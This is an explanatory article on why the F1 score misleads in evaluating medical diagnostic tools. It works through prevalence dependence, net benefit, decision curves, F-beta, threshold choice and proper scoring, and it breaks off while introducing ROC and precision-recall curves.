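*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition designed around this problem. Eleven teams submitted software that looks for early tumours in endoscopy images of patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that increases the risk of cancer. These patients have regular endoscopies so that doctors can catch tumours early, but well under 1% of them develop cancer each year. The test set had 23,176 images without a tumour and 3,232 with one, so 12% were positive. The organisers put the realistic ratio at 100 normal images to 1 tumour image, so they kept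 all the normal images, drew a random sample of the tumour images to match that ratio, and repeated this 1,000 times. Several entries separated the two kinds of image well, but for most of them precision at a sensitivity of 90% was low.

The organisers did not use F1, but it would have depended heavily on the ratio of negative to positive images. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% and an assumed specificity of 95% would have an F1 of 0.92 on a test set with equal numbers of each, 0.80 on the full test set and 0.26 with 100 negatives for every positive.

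The same problem affects comparisons between papers. Lavazza and Morasca examined a study that compared new pneumonia detectors for chest X-rays with 18 other methods. They calculated from the published measures that the share of X-rays with pneumonia ranged from 43.5% to 72.9%. Over that range, the F1 score for flagging every X-ray rises from 0.61 to 0.84. Another paper compared its method of detecting COVID-19 from recorded coughs with an earlier method that supposedly used the same data, but the prevalence was 89% in one test and about 50% in the other. Lavazza and Morasca add that researchers often report F1 so that readers can compare their results with earlier papers that used it. Those comparisons are fair only if the test sets have a similar prevalence.

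A change in prevalence can reverse which of two tools has the higher F1. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example from outside medicine, with two programs that check whether a text violates a policy. The test set had 1,000 texts, and 8.3% were violations. Program A had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and Program B had 0.57 and 0.92. F1 was 0.45 for A and 0.47 for B. If half the texts had been violations, the same sensitivities and specificities would have given an F1 of 0.80 for A and 0.69 for B. A has the higher F1 when prevalence is above about 11%.

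One remedy is to pick a reference prevalence and put the corresponding r into the formula for every tool, so that the result no longer depends on the proportion of cases in the test set. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, uses this method under the name "calibrated F1". Someone still has to choose the reference, and for a diagnostic tool the sensible choice is the prevalence where doctors will use it.

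### Recovering specificity from a paper that omits it

This calculation requires specificity, which many papers do not report. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* is a systematic review of studies that checked the diagnoses recorded in health databases. Of these studies, 89% measured precision but only 59% measured specificity.

A reader can often work out the missing figure by the method used for Clinic A, with prevalence in place of the numbers of ill and healthy people:

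1 − Sp = Se × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

In the running example of 1,000 patients, sensitivity is 0.80, prevalence is 0.10 and precision is 0.47. The false positive rate is 0.80 × 0.111 × 1.128, or 0.10, so specificity is 0.90, which matches the example's actual value. If a paper gives F1 and sensitivity but not precision, precision can be calculated as F1 × Se / (2Se − F1).

Rounding has little effect on the calculated specificity when the condition is uncommon. If each of the three inputs in the example is off by up to 0.005, specificity is between 89.1% and 90.8%. The error grows with prevalence because the formula multiplies by p / (1 − p). If a paper reports a prevalence of 0.90, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a precision of 0.95, the calculated specificity is 57%, but the true figure could be between 50% and 64%. Readers should use the underlying counts of ill and healthy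 people where a paper provides them.

If a paper omits prevalence but gives accuracy, sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), prevalence can be calculated as (accuracy − Sp) / (Se − Sp). Baygin and colleagues show that rounding can make the result very imprecise. An accuracy of 0.89, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 are consistent with any prevalence from 0 to 20%, whereas four decimals instead of two narrow the range to between 9.9% and 10.1%. They also warn that such formulas assume a single table of results. Many papers instead report averages over several rounds of testing, and in one of Baygin and colleagues' examples such averages implied a prevalence of 21.3% when the real one was 20%.

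### A language model that reads clinical notes

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models with Human Expertise for Disease Detection*, used a small language model to identify patients who had had a heart attack or had diabetes or hypertension. They studied 3,088 patients hospitalized in Alberta, Canada, in 2015 whose records were linked to a heart registry. The software selected relevant passages from about 551,000 clinical notes, and the model answered yes or no for each condition. Pan and colleagues compared the answers with the registry diagnoses and reported sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, from which F1 can be calculated.

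| | Heart attack | Diabetes | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 55.4% | 27.7% | 65.9% |
| Sensitivity | 88.3% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| Specificity | 63.4% | 85.5% | 32.6% |
| Precision | 76.5% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| F1 | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.818 |
| F1 if everybody is flagged | 0.713 | 0.433 | 0.794 |

For hypertension, the tool wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the patients who did not have the condition, yet its F1 was only 0.002 lower than for heart attacks. Its F1 was the lowest of the three for diabetes, even though its specificity was by far the highest there and its sensitivity was above 90%.

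Differences in the baseline explain the odd order of the F1 scores. Hypertension was so common among these heart patients that labelling all of them hypertensive would have given an F1 of 0.794, the same as the tool's for diabetes. The tool beat the baseline by 0.36 for diabetes, 0.11 for heart attacks and 0.02 for hypertension. If all three conditions had been as common as diabetes, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the F1 scores would have been 0.79 for diabetes, 0.62 for heart attacks and 0.51 for hypertension, the same order as their specificities.

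The specificities may be somewhat too low. Pan and colleagues estimate that in about a quarter of the false positives, the notes mentioned the diagnosis but the registry did not. Another 40% to 50% were patients with strong signs of the condition, such as high blood pressure readings and drugs to treat them.

The study also tests the formula for recovering specificity, because the paper publishes the true values. For diabetes the formula gives 85.4%, against a published 85.5%. For heart attacks it gives 66.3% instead of 63.4%, and for hypertension 29.8% instead of 32.6%. Rounding cannot explain gaps of about three percentage points, because the paper gives its figures to one decimal place. The published predictive values would fit if the prevalence were about 57.5% for heart attacks and 65% for hypertension, so Pan and colleagues may have calculated accuracy on a slightly different set of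 patients from the cohort they describe. At these prevalences, an error of one or two percentage points in p can change the recovered specificity by three.

Comparing F1 scores between papers can be misleading. In a similar study, *Zero-shot learning for clinical phenotyping*, Neves, Moreira and colleagues (2025) asked several language models which of 20 chronic conditions each of 1,000 patients of a Lisbon hospital had, based on summaries of their coded records. The paper reports precision, sensitivity, F1 and accuracy, but not specificity. The weakest model, Llama 3 8b, had a sensitivity of 0.73, precision of 0.44 and F1 of 0.55. The accuracy figures imply that about 7% of the 20,000 patient-condition pairs were positive, so Llama's specificity was about 93%. The Alberta tool had a higher F1 on hypertension, 0.82, but its specificity was only 33%.

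If the two prevalences were swapped, Llama's F1 would be 0.83 at 65.9%, and the Alberta tool's F1 for hypertension would be 0.17 at 7%. This does not prove that Llama is the better tool, because the two studies used different records and different reference standards. But the gap between F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.82 is not evidence that Llama is worse.

### One average for many conditions

Tools that detect many conditions have an F1 score for each, and papers usually combine these scores into a macro, micro or weighted average. In the three-group example from Baygin and colleagues, the groups have 800, 150 and 50 patients and F1 scores of 0.944, 0.733 and 0.444. The macro average, which counts every group equally, is 0.707, while the micro average is 0.890. The weighted average is 0.888, because the largest group gets 80% of the weight.

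Macro F1 makes failures on rare groups visible, but chance also affects the scores of those groups the most. If a group has five patients and the tool finds two of them without any false alarms, its F1 is 0.57. Finding one more raises it to 0.75, which moves a macro average over three groups by 0.06. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) reports all three averages but treats micro F1 as the main one because several of its categories contained very few letters. However, a tool can do badly on rare categories and barely change its micro F1.

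Macro F1 also depends on prevalence. False positives for a rare group are patients from the other groups, so the tool's precision for the rare group falls when the others grow, even if its error rates within each group stay the same. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) makes this point and describes a correction that rescales the table so that all groups have the same size before the scores are calculated.

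When a patient can have several conditions at once, as in Alberta, micro F1 no longer equals accuracy, because its totals leave out the true negatives for every condition. For the Alberta tool, macro F1 is 0.811 and both micro and weighted F1 are 0.814. These averages don't show that the tool correctly rules out hypertension in only a third of the patients without it.

"Macro F1" is ambiguous. Neves and colleagues use it for the average of two F1 scores, one with "condition present" as the positive class and one with "condition absent", each pooled across all 20 conditions. For GPT-4o, the best model, the "present" score was 0.92 and the average was 0.96. The difference was much larger for a method that used only diagnosis codes and found 36% of the cases. Its "present" score was 0.51 but its macro F1 was 0.74, because most conditions are absent in most patients and its "absent" score was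 about 0.97.

### When sensitivity and specificity change too

All the calculations so far assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Baygin and colleagues make this assumption in their example, but note that it rarely holds in real data. A hospital ward usually has a higher prevalence than a family doctor's practice because doctors have selected the patients. The ill patients on the ward also tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Those without the condition often have something similar, so the condition is harder to rule out in them than in healthy volunteers. Researchers call this the spectrum effect.

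*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a review article, cites an analysis of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. About one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. The review also describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, a positive result was 17 times as likely in those with the disease as in those without it, but only 3.8 times as likely among patients with higher blood pressure.

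A change of this size can matter for F1. Suppose a tool with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 moves from a clinic with 10% prevalence to one with 30%. If both stay the same, F1 rises from 0.59 to 0.79. If specificity instead falls by 0.1 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence, F1 rises to 0.77. If it falls by 0.5 points, F1 rises to 0.71.

The effect of the population on sensitivity and specificity varies in direction from test to test, which makes it harder to adjust for. In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) used 156 studies to compare the accuracy of 13 tests in patients seeking help for the first time and in patients referred to a specialist. They found no pattern that applied to all the tests. For all seven symptoms and signs they examined,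 sensitivity was 3 to 30 percentage points higher before referral, although tests are usually expected to have higher sensitivity and lower specificity after referral. A rapid influenza test also had a sensitivity 21 points higher before referral, with almost the same specificity. A stool test for bowel disease, at the lower of two cut-offs, had a sensitivity 7 points lower and a specificity 19 points lower before referral.

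F1 is hard to predict when prevalence, sensitivity and specificity all change. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) considers a condition that becomes rarer while sensitivity falls and specificity rises, and argues that F1 still falls. The argument assumes that the changes are of similar size. If the false positive rate drops faster than the number of healthy people per ill person grows, F1 can rise.

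Recalculating a score for a new prevalence does not correct for other differences between populations. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of AI models that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, reweights its results to several chosen prevalences but cautions that this does not remove differences in how severe the disease is or how the images were taken. A calibrated F1 also corrects only for the share of ill people in the test set, so a clinic whose patients differ in other ways needs to measure sensitivity and specificity on its own patients.

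## Does a higher F1 mean a more useful test?

A test is useful if patients fare better when doctors act on its results than when they act without it. That depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm, which F1 doesn't take into account. A test with a higher F1 can therefore be less useful than one with a lower F1. Medical researchers usually measure usefulness with net benefit, which weights false alarms by how harmful they are relative to missed cases.

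### Threshold probability and net benefit

Suppose a doctor would recommend a biopsy to anyone whose risk of cancer is at least 10%. This 10% is the doctor's threshold probability, t, the risk at which a biopsy and no biopsy seem equally good. Out of ten patients with exactly that risk, one on average has cancer and nine do not. If biopsying all ten is as good as biopsying none, the benefit of finding the one cancer must equal the harm of nine unnecessary biopsies. The doctor therefore accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. At a threshold of 5% the limit is 19, and at 20% it is four.

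Net benefit uses this exchange rate to subtract false positives from true positives, where N is the number of people tested:

Net benefit = TP / N − FP / N × t / (1 − t)

In the running example of 1,000 patients, the tool finds 80 of 100 cases and raises 90 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.09 × 1/9, or 0.07. A tool that finds 70 cases per 1,000 patients and raises no false alarms has the same net benefit. Users should compare this net benefit with that of two strategies that need no test. Biopsying nobody always has a net benefit of 0. Biopsying everybody has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90 × 1/9, which is also 0 here because the prevalence equals the threshold.

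Researchers can find the exchange rate by asking doctors the largest number of patients they would biopsy to find one cancer, as *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests. They can also calculate it from the consequences of each outcome. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues did this for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019). They assumed that 95% of women with a missed cancer would die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of women whose cancer was found, so finding a cancer is worth 80 points. They put the harm of unnecessary surgery at 5 points, for its complications, and the harm of a true negative at 0, because ultrasound is very safe. Finding one cancer is therefore worth 16 unnecessary operations, and the risk threshold is 1/17, or about 6%.

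Net benefit accounts for true negatives, although its formula, like that of F1, does not contain them. Van Calster and colleagues explain that the harm of a false positive is the difference between treating a healthy person needlessly and correctly leaving that person alone, so the value of a true negative is already part of the exchange rate. The formula also divides by N, the number of people tested, so the result depends on everyone tested. The table shows the effect in clinics A, B and C, where the tool had an F1 of 0.80 each time, assuming that doctors in all three would treat at a risk of 10% or higher.

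| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Net benefit of the tool | 0.622 | 0.389 | 0.039 |
| Net benefit of treating everybody | 0.778 | 0.444 | −0.056 |
| Net benefit of treating nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Clinic C should use the tool. A patient who tests negative still has an 80% risk in Clinic A and a 20% risk in Clinic B, so doctors in both clinics would want to treat that patient anyway. The tool's net benefit is highest in Clinic A because most patients there are ill, so it is essential to compare it with the net benefit of treating everybody.

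Doctors and patients disagree about thresholds, so researchers calculate net benefit at many of them and plot a decision curve, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical one. The graph usually includes a line for treating everybody and a flat line at zero for treating nobody (*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, 2025). Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading the axes as "preference" and "benefit". On the preference axis, a young, healthy patient who is worried about cancer sits further left than an older patient who has other illnesses and dislikes invasive procedures. For ADNEX, the curve lies above both lines at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians considered reasonable.

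### Four tests for one cancer

Assel and Vickers compared F1 with net benefit in an invented example. A cancer can become incurable if doctors miss it, so most clinicians would biopsy at a risk of 5% to 10%. The four available tests range from specific to very sensitive. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients at 20% prevalence, with the F1 scores recalculated to three decimals.

| Test (sensitivity / specificity) | Biopsies | Cancers found | F1 | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 5% |
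|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 90% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.600 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| 90% / 60% | 5,000 | 1,800 | 0.514 | 0.144 | 0.163 |
| 95% / 50% | 5,900 | 1,900 | 0.481 | 0.146 | 0.169 |
| 99% / 47% | 6,220 | 1,980 | 0.482 | 0.151 | 0.176 |
| Biopsy everybody | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.158 |

Counting the extra biopsies needed to find each extra cancer gives the right order. Moving from the 60/90 test to the 90/60 test adds 3,000 biopsies and finds 600 more cancers, or five biopsies per extra cancer. The next two moves take nine and four biopsies per extra cancer. A doctor with a 10% threshold would accept up to ten, so each test is better than the one above it. Biopsying everybody instead of using the 99/47 test would add 3,780 biopsies and find 20 more cancers, or 189 biopsies per extra cancer, which is far too many.

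Net benefit gives the same order, and F1 ranks the 60/90 test first by a wide margin. At a threshold of 10%, that test has the same net benefit as biopsying everybody, 0.111. It spares 7,200 healthy patients a biopsy and misses 800 cancers, or nine spared biopsies per missed cancer, which is the ratio at which the doctor considers the two outcomes balanced. At a threshold of 5%, the test would do clearly more harm than biopsying everybody without testing, even though it has the highest F1.

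Assel and Vickers write that F1 ranks the tests in "the complete opposite direction" to the correct order, which is slightly overstated. Their table rounds the F1 of the two most sensitive tests to 48%, but at three decimals the 99/47 test is just ahead, 0.482 to 0.481. F1 still puts the worst test first and the best test third.

They then repeated the comparison at two lower prevalences.

| Prevalence | Highest F1 | Highest net benefit at 10% | Highest net benefit at 5% |
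|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60/90 (0.60) | 99/47 (0.151) | 99/47 (0.176) |
| 12.5% | 60/90 (0.52) | 90/60 (0.074) | 99/47 (0.099) |
| 9% | 60/90 (0.46) | 60/90 (0.044) | 99/47 (0.064) |

The test with the higher net benefit also changes as the cancer becomes rarer, but for a reason that a doctor can check. At a prevalence of 12.5%, the 99/47 test requires 1,250 more biopsies per 10,000 patients than the 90/60 test and finds about 113 more cancers. That is 11 biopsies per extra cancer, just above the limit of ten. F1 and net benefit rank the tests the same way in only one of the six comparisons, at a prevalence of 9% and a threshold of 10%. Assel and Vickers consider this case unusual because the average patient's risk is below the biopsy threshold even before the test.

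Net benefit was bound to do well in this experiment because its formula is based on the same rule of ten biopsies per cancer. Vickers also helped introduce decision curves in 2006. The more important result is how far F1 departs from that rule, which anyone can check from the counts. That departure also depends on the example. If doctors would biopsy only at a risk above 20%, perhaps because the biopsy was dangerous, the 60/90 test would have the highest net benefit at a prevalence of 20%, and F1 would rank it correctly.

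Rearranging the two formulas shows that the test with the highest F1 always has the highest net benefit at a threshold of half its F1 score. In this example, that threshold is 30% at a prevalence of 20%, 26% at a prevalence of 12.5% and 23% at 9%. Someone who chooses by F1 is treating one cancer found as worth only two or three unnecessary biopsies, whereas the doctors in the example put it at nine to 19. The ratio implied by F1 also changes with prevalence, even though the cancer and the biopsy are the same.

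### Can another β fix the problem?

Raising the F-score's weight β favours sensitivity, which may suit a dangerous cancer better than F1, but it does not always put the most useful test first. Assel and Vickers tested this. At a prevalence of 20%, F2 correctly puts the 99/47 test first but ranks the 90/60 test above the 95/50 test, while F3 gets the whole order right. At a prevalence of 12.5%, however, F3 is highest for the 99/47 test, although the 90/60 test is best at a threshold of 10%. At a prevalence of 9% and a threshold of 5%, F3 is highest for the 90/60 test by a very small margin, but net benefit is highest for the 99/47 test.

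The same rearrangement explains these results. For any β, the test with the highest Fβ has the highest net benefit at a threshold of its Fβ / (1 + β²).

| Prevalence | Threshold implied by F1 | Threshold implied by F2 | Threshold implied by F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 14% | 8% |
| 12.5% | 26% | 12% | 7% |
| 9% | 23% | 11% | 6% |

For a doctor with a threshold of 10%, F2 is a much better choice than F1 and picks the test with the highest net benefit at all three prevalences. For a doctor with a threshold of 5%, it picks the wrong test at prevalences of 12.5% and 9%. A β that picks the best test can also still rank the others incorrectly. At a prevalence of 20%, the 99/47 test comes first once β exceeds 1.9, but the 95/50 test overtakes the 90/60 test only when β reaches about 2.4. At a prevalence of 9% and a threshold of 10%, the full order is right only if β is between about 1.5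 and 2.25, so no single β gives the right order in both cases.

Someone who knew the prevalence and the threshold could work out a suitable β for each population, but would already have everything needed to calculate net benefit. Assel and Vickers add that doctors can usually say at what risk they would do a biopsy, whereas the difference between a β of 2.3 and a β of 2.5 is hard to interpret.

Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, approach the F-score from computer vision and view it more favorably. They prove that rankings by Fβ are logically consistent for every β, and that they form the shortest path from the ranking by precision to the ranking by sensitivity. But in a medical imaging challenge with 16 entries, increasing β from zero produced 44 different rankings. They also prove that no single β suits every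 prevalence. For any β, ranking by Fβ becomes more like ranking by precision alone as a condition becomes rarer, and more like ranking by sensitivity alone as it becomes more common.

This happens quickly for the four cancer tests. At a prevalence of 1%, even F3, which is supposed to favour sensitivity strongly, is 0.31 for the 60/90 test and at most 0.18 for the other three. Screening programmes often work at this prevalence or lower, and they are where people most want a sensitive test.

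An Fβ score cannot show that a doctor should ignore a test, whatever the value of β. Assel and Vickers consider a cancer with a prevalence of 0.1%, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a doctor who would do at most 20 biopsies to find one cancer. Their published counts do not match that prevalence, but the correct counts lead to the same conclusion. Of 10,000 patients, the test flags 1,007 and finds eight cancers, or one for every 126 biopsies. Its net benefit at the doctor's threshold of 5% is −0.004, so biopsying nobody is better. The F1 for biopsying nobody is 0 when calculated from the counts and undefined when calculated from precision, because nobody has a positive result. Any test that finds a single cancer therefore has a higher F1 than doing nothing, however many healthy people have a biopsy because of it.

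### The threshold that maximises F1

The four cancer tests give only a yes or no. For tools that produce probabilities, some developers pick the decision threshold with the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) showed in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, if the probabilities are well calibrated, this threshold is half of the best F1 score the tool can achieve.

F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of people flagged and the number who are ill. Suppose an evaluator flags patients one at a time, from highest risk to lowest. Flagging a patient with risk s adds 2s to the top of the fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom, which raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. To maximize F1, the evaluator should therefore stop when the risk falls to half the current F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*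 (2023) derives the same result with calculus.

This rule doesn't depend on how severe the disease is or how burdensome the treatment is. If a tool for a deadly cancer and a tool for a harmless rash both have a best F1 of 0.80, the F1-maximising threshold is 40% for both. The threshold can never be above 50%, because F1 can't exceed 1. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decision theory, where the threshold depends only on how harmful the two kinds of mistake are.

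The rule also makes one patient's result depend on the other patients in the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of someone with a 10% risk. If everyone else has a lower risk, the rule flags that person. If everyone else has a 50% risk and the group is large, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so the rule doesn't flag the same person. A doctor who knew the patient's risk was 10% would have no reason to decide differently because of the other patients' risks.

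The extreme case is a tool that gives everyone the same risk estimate. As with random flagging, its F1 is highest when it flags everybody. Judged by net benefit, treating everybody is right only if the prevalence is above the doctor's threshold. Lipton and colleagues saw this problem in a system that assigns 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. If the system has lost the information it needs to recognise a rare label, maximising macro F1 leads it to assign that label frequently. A diagnostic tool with separately tuned thresholds for many conditions could fail in the same way.

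Baygin and colleagues calculated the cost per 1,000 patients at each of the five thresholds they applied to their simulated scores for 2,000 patients. They assumed that a missed case costs as much as 20 false alarms.

| Threshold | Rule that chose it | F1 | Cost per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.280 | Sensitivity of at least 0.95 | 0.52 | 274.0 |
| 0.353 | Lowest cost | 0.59 | 279.5 |
| 0.415 | Highest Youden's index | 0.64 | 308.0 |
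| 0.500 | Default | 0.70 | 414.0 |
| 0.568 | Highest F1 | 0.74 | 473.5 |

Cost rises with F1 throughout the table, and the F1-maximising threshold costs 73% more than the threshold with the lowest cost. The lowest-cost rule ranked second because its threshold came from a separate set of patients. The result depends on the assumed cost ratio of 20 to 1 between a missed case and a false alarm. If a missed case cost less than about five false alarms, the F1-maximising threshold would have the lowest cost of the five. The scores were also not well-calibrated probabilities. If they had been, the F1-maximising threshold would have been about 0.37, half of the best F1, rather than 0.568.

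Real data show the same conflict. Wynants and colleagues report the sensitivity and specificity of ADNEX at several thresholds in a dataset where 41% of the women had cancer. F1 calculated from these figures is 0.77 at their cost-based threshold of 6% and 0.84 at 31%, the threshold that minimises wrong classifications. Per 1,000 women, moving from 6% to 31% avoids about 142 unnecessary operations but misses about 41 more cancers. That is between three and four operations avoided per additional missed cancer, whereas the 6% threshold assumes that missing one cancer is as bad as 16 unnecessary operations.

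Some developers still choose the threshold that maximises F1. *RDE-DR*, a 2026 paper on software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, sets its threshold where F1 is highest on the test data. Choosing the threshold on the test data is a separate problem, because it fits the threshold to chance features of the same patients used to measure the software's performance. Wynants and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen from the data can change from one sample to the next, especially when the samples are small.

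### When better probabilities lower the score

Van Calster and colleagues judge measures partly by whether they are "proper". A measure is proper if, on average, no set of probabilities can score better than the correct ones. If a measure is improper, a developer can raise the score by making the probabilities less accurate.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with the ADNEX model, applied to 894 women with an ovarian tumour, of whom 434 had cancer. There were 23% more cancers than the model predicted, so they corrected its probabilities with a simple statistical adjustment that kept the women in the same order of risk. They then compared the model before and after the correction at the usual threshold of 10%.

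| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers predicted, compared with cancers observed | 19% too few | Equal |
| True positives | 414 | 427 |
| False negatives | 20 | 7 |
| False positives | 164 | 269 |
| Sensitivity | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The correction moved 118 women from below the threshold to above it, and 13 of them had cancer. Their average risk was therefore 11%, so a doctor who operates at 10% should want them in the high-risk group, but only by a small margin, which is why net benefit hardly changed. F1 fell by 0.06 because flagging a group of patients raises F1 only if their average risk is more than half the current score, which was 41% here. A developer who went by F1 would have rejected the correction even though it did what it should.

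Van Calster and colleagues fitted the correction to the same 894 women, so the corrected probabilities look a little better than they would in new patients. The gain in net benefit of 0.001 is also too small to show that the corrected model leads to better decisions at this threshold. The case is still strong evidence that F1 can mislead, because F1 dropped sharply when nothing of clinical value had got worse.

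A simulation avoids both problems, because the researchers know the true risks. Van Calster and colleagues generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients with a prevalence of about 30%, and compared the true probabilities with ten distorted versions at a threshold of 10%. Five of the distorted versions had a higher average F1 than the true probabilities. The highest F1 was 0.563, compared with 0.500 for the true probabilities, and came from a version that pushed risks below the prevalence towards 0 and risks above it towards 1. That version's net benefit was 0.183, compared with 0.231 for the true probabilities. None of the ten versions had a higher net benefit than the true probabilities.

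Van Calster and colleagues say that F1 behaves properly when the decision threshold equals the prevalence. Lipton and colleagues' rule is that the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 score, so this can only be approximately true. In the simulation, half of the F1 score at a threshold equal to the prevalence was 0.28, close to the prevalence of 0.30. But for a condition with a prevalence of 1% and a tool with a best F1 of 0.50, the F1-maximising threshold would be 25%.

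The review checks whether each of 32 measures is proper and whether it has a clear purpose, meaning that it either describes statistical performance alone or measures the value of decisions with explicit weights for the harm of mistakes. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, including net benefit and the area under the ROC curve. Fourteen meet one, and F1 is the only measure that meets neither. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reports the same count.

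F1 shares the first failure with accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, which are also improper at a fixed threshold. A developer can always raise sensitivity, for example, by exaggerating every risk. Van Calster and colleagues accept sensitivity and specificity as descriptions if a paper reports both. Only F1 fails both criteria. By leaving out true negatives, it makes an implicit judgement about which mistakes matter, and nobody can state or change that judgement. Vickers is an author of both this review and the experiment with four tests, so the two are not independent. Mathematical results from machine learning researchers, Lipton and colleagues and Piérard and colleagues, point the same way. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions, where true negatives have no clear definition.

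### What net benefit cannot do

Net benefit requires a threshold, and people may not agree on one. Wynants and colleagues point out that a universal threshold is often impossible, because costs differ between health systems and even accepted thresholds change. In 2013, American cardiology societies lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for heart disease, and a later guideline from another American body raised it. A decision curve helps if one tool is best over the whole range of reasonable thresholds. If the curves of two tools cross within that range, the choice depends on whose preferences count.

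Researchers can also misuse the curve by using it to choose the threshold. *Beyond Sarcopenia*, a 2026 study of 130 people who had had COVID-19, built a model to decide whom to refer for lasting functional limitations. It adopted a 70% threshold because the model's advantage over referring everybody or nobody was greatest there. That threshold implies that an unnecessary referral does more than twice as much harm as a needed one does good, which few doctors would accept. Half of the people the model cleared had a limitation.

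The peak is at 70% because that is the prevalence in this study, where 91 of the 130 people had a limitation. It does not reflect what patients want. At thresholds below the prevalence, referring everybody is the better of the two simple strategies, and a good model's advantage over it grows as the threshold rises. Above the prevalence, referring nobody is better, and the model's advantage shrinks as the threshold rises. A well-calibrated model's advantage is therefore always greatest where the threshold equals the prevalence.

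The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, so a net benefit of 0.04 is excellent for a condition that affects 5% of patients and poor for one that affects 50%. Some researchers divide net benefit by the prevalence so that the maximum is always 1, but Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists object, because a test's usefulness depends partly on how many people can benefit.

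The dependence becomes a problem when a study's patients differ from the people doctors will test. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, a 2025 study, calculated a decision curve from a sample in which 33.8% of patients had sepsis. The researchers warn that sepsis prevalence in emergency departments is 5% to 15%, so their net benefit is too high.

An artificially high prevalence can also make a good test look useless. At a threshold of 10%, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has a net benefit of 0.263 when prevalence is 33.8%, slightly less than the 0.264 from treating everybody. When prevalence is 10%, the test's net benefit is 0.070 and treating everybody gives 0. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* recommends adjusting net benefit to the average risk in the population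 where doctors will use the tool. The adjustment is simple if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in that population, but if they change, it has the same weakness as a calibrated F1.

The size of a difference in net benefit also depends on the unit. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that one can calculate net benefit for treated or untreated people. Its example compares a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% with one that reaches 99% on both, at a prevalence of 50%. At a threshold of 10%, the better test is ahead by 0.05 when net benefit is calculated for treated people and by 0.45 when it is calculated for untreated people. These figures describe the same advantage, because the first is in units of cases found, the second is in units of healthy people spared treatment, and at this threshold one case is worth nine healthy people. The order of the tests never changes,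 but a reader who doesn't know the unit could badly misjudge the gap between them.

The standard formula also assumes that the test itself does no harm, which is reasonable for an ultrasound scan but not for an invasive test. And it assumes a single decision between two options, whereas many tools inform a range of choices, such as how soon to see a patient again. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure to such decisions.

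## Are precision-recall curves better than ROC curves for rare conditions?

Rarity alone does not make precision-recall curves better than ROC curves, although many machine learning researchers believe it does. Both curves show a tool's performance at every decision threshold, whereas F1 depends on one chosen threshold. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity and, like F1, leaves out true negatives. Researchers usually summarize each curve by the area under it (AUROC or AUPRC), and most of the dispute is about which area to use when choosing between tools.

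### From a ranked list to two curves

Suppose a tool scores ten patients, four of whom have the condition. An evaluator sorts them by score and lowers the threshold past one patient at a time.

| Threshold | Patient at that score | TP | FP | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Ill | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | Ill | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
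| 0.80 | Healthy | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | Ill | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
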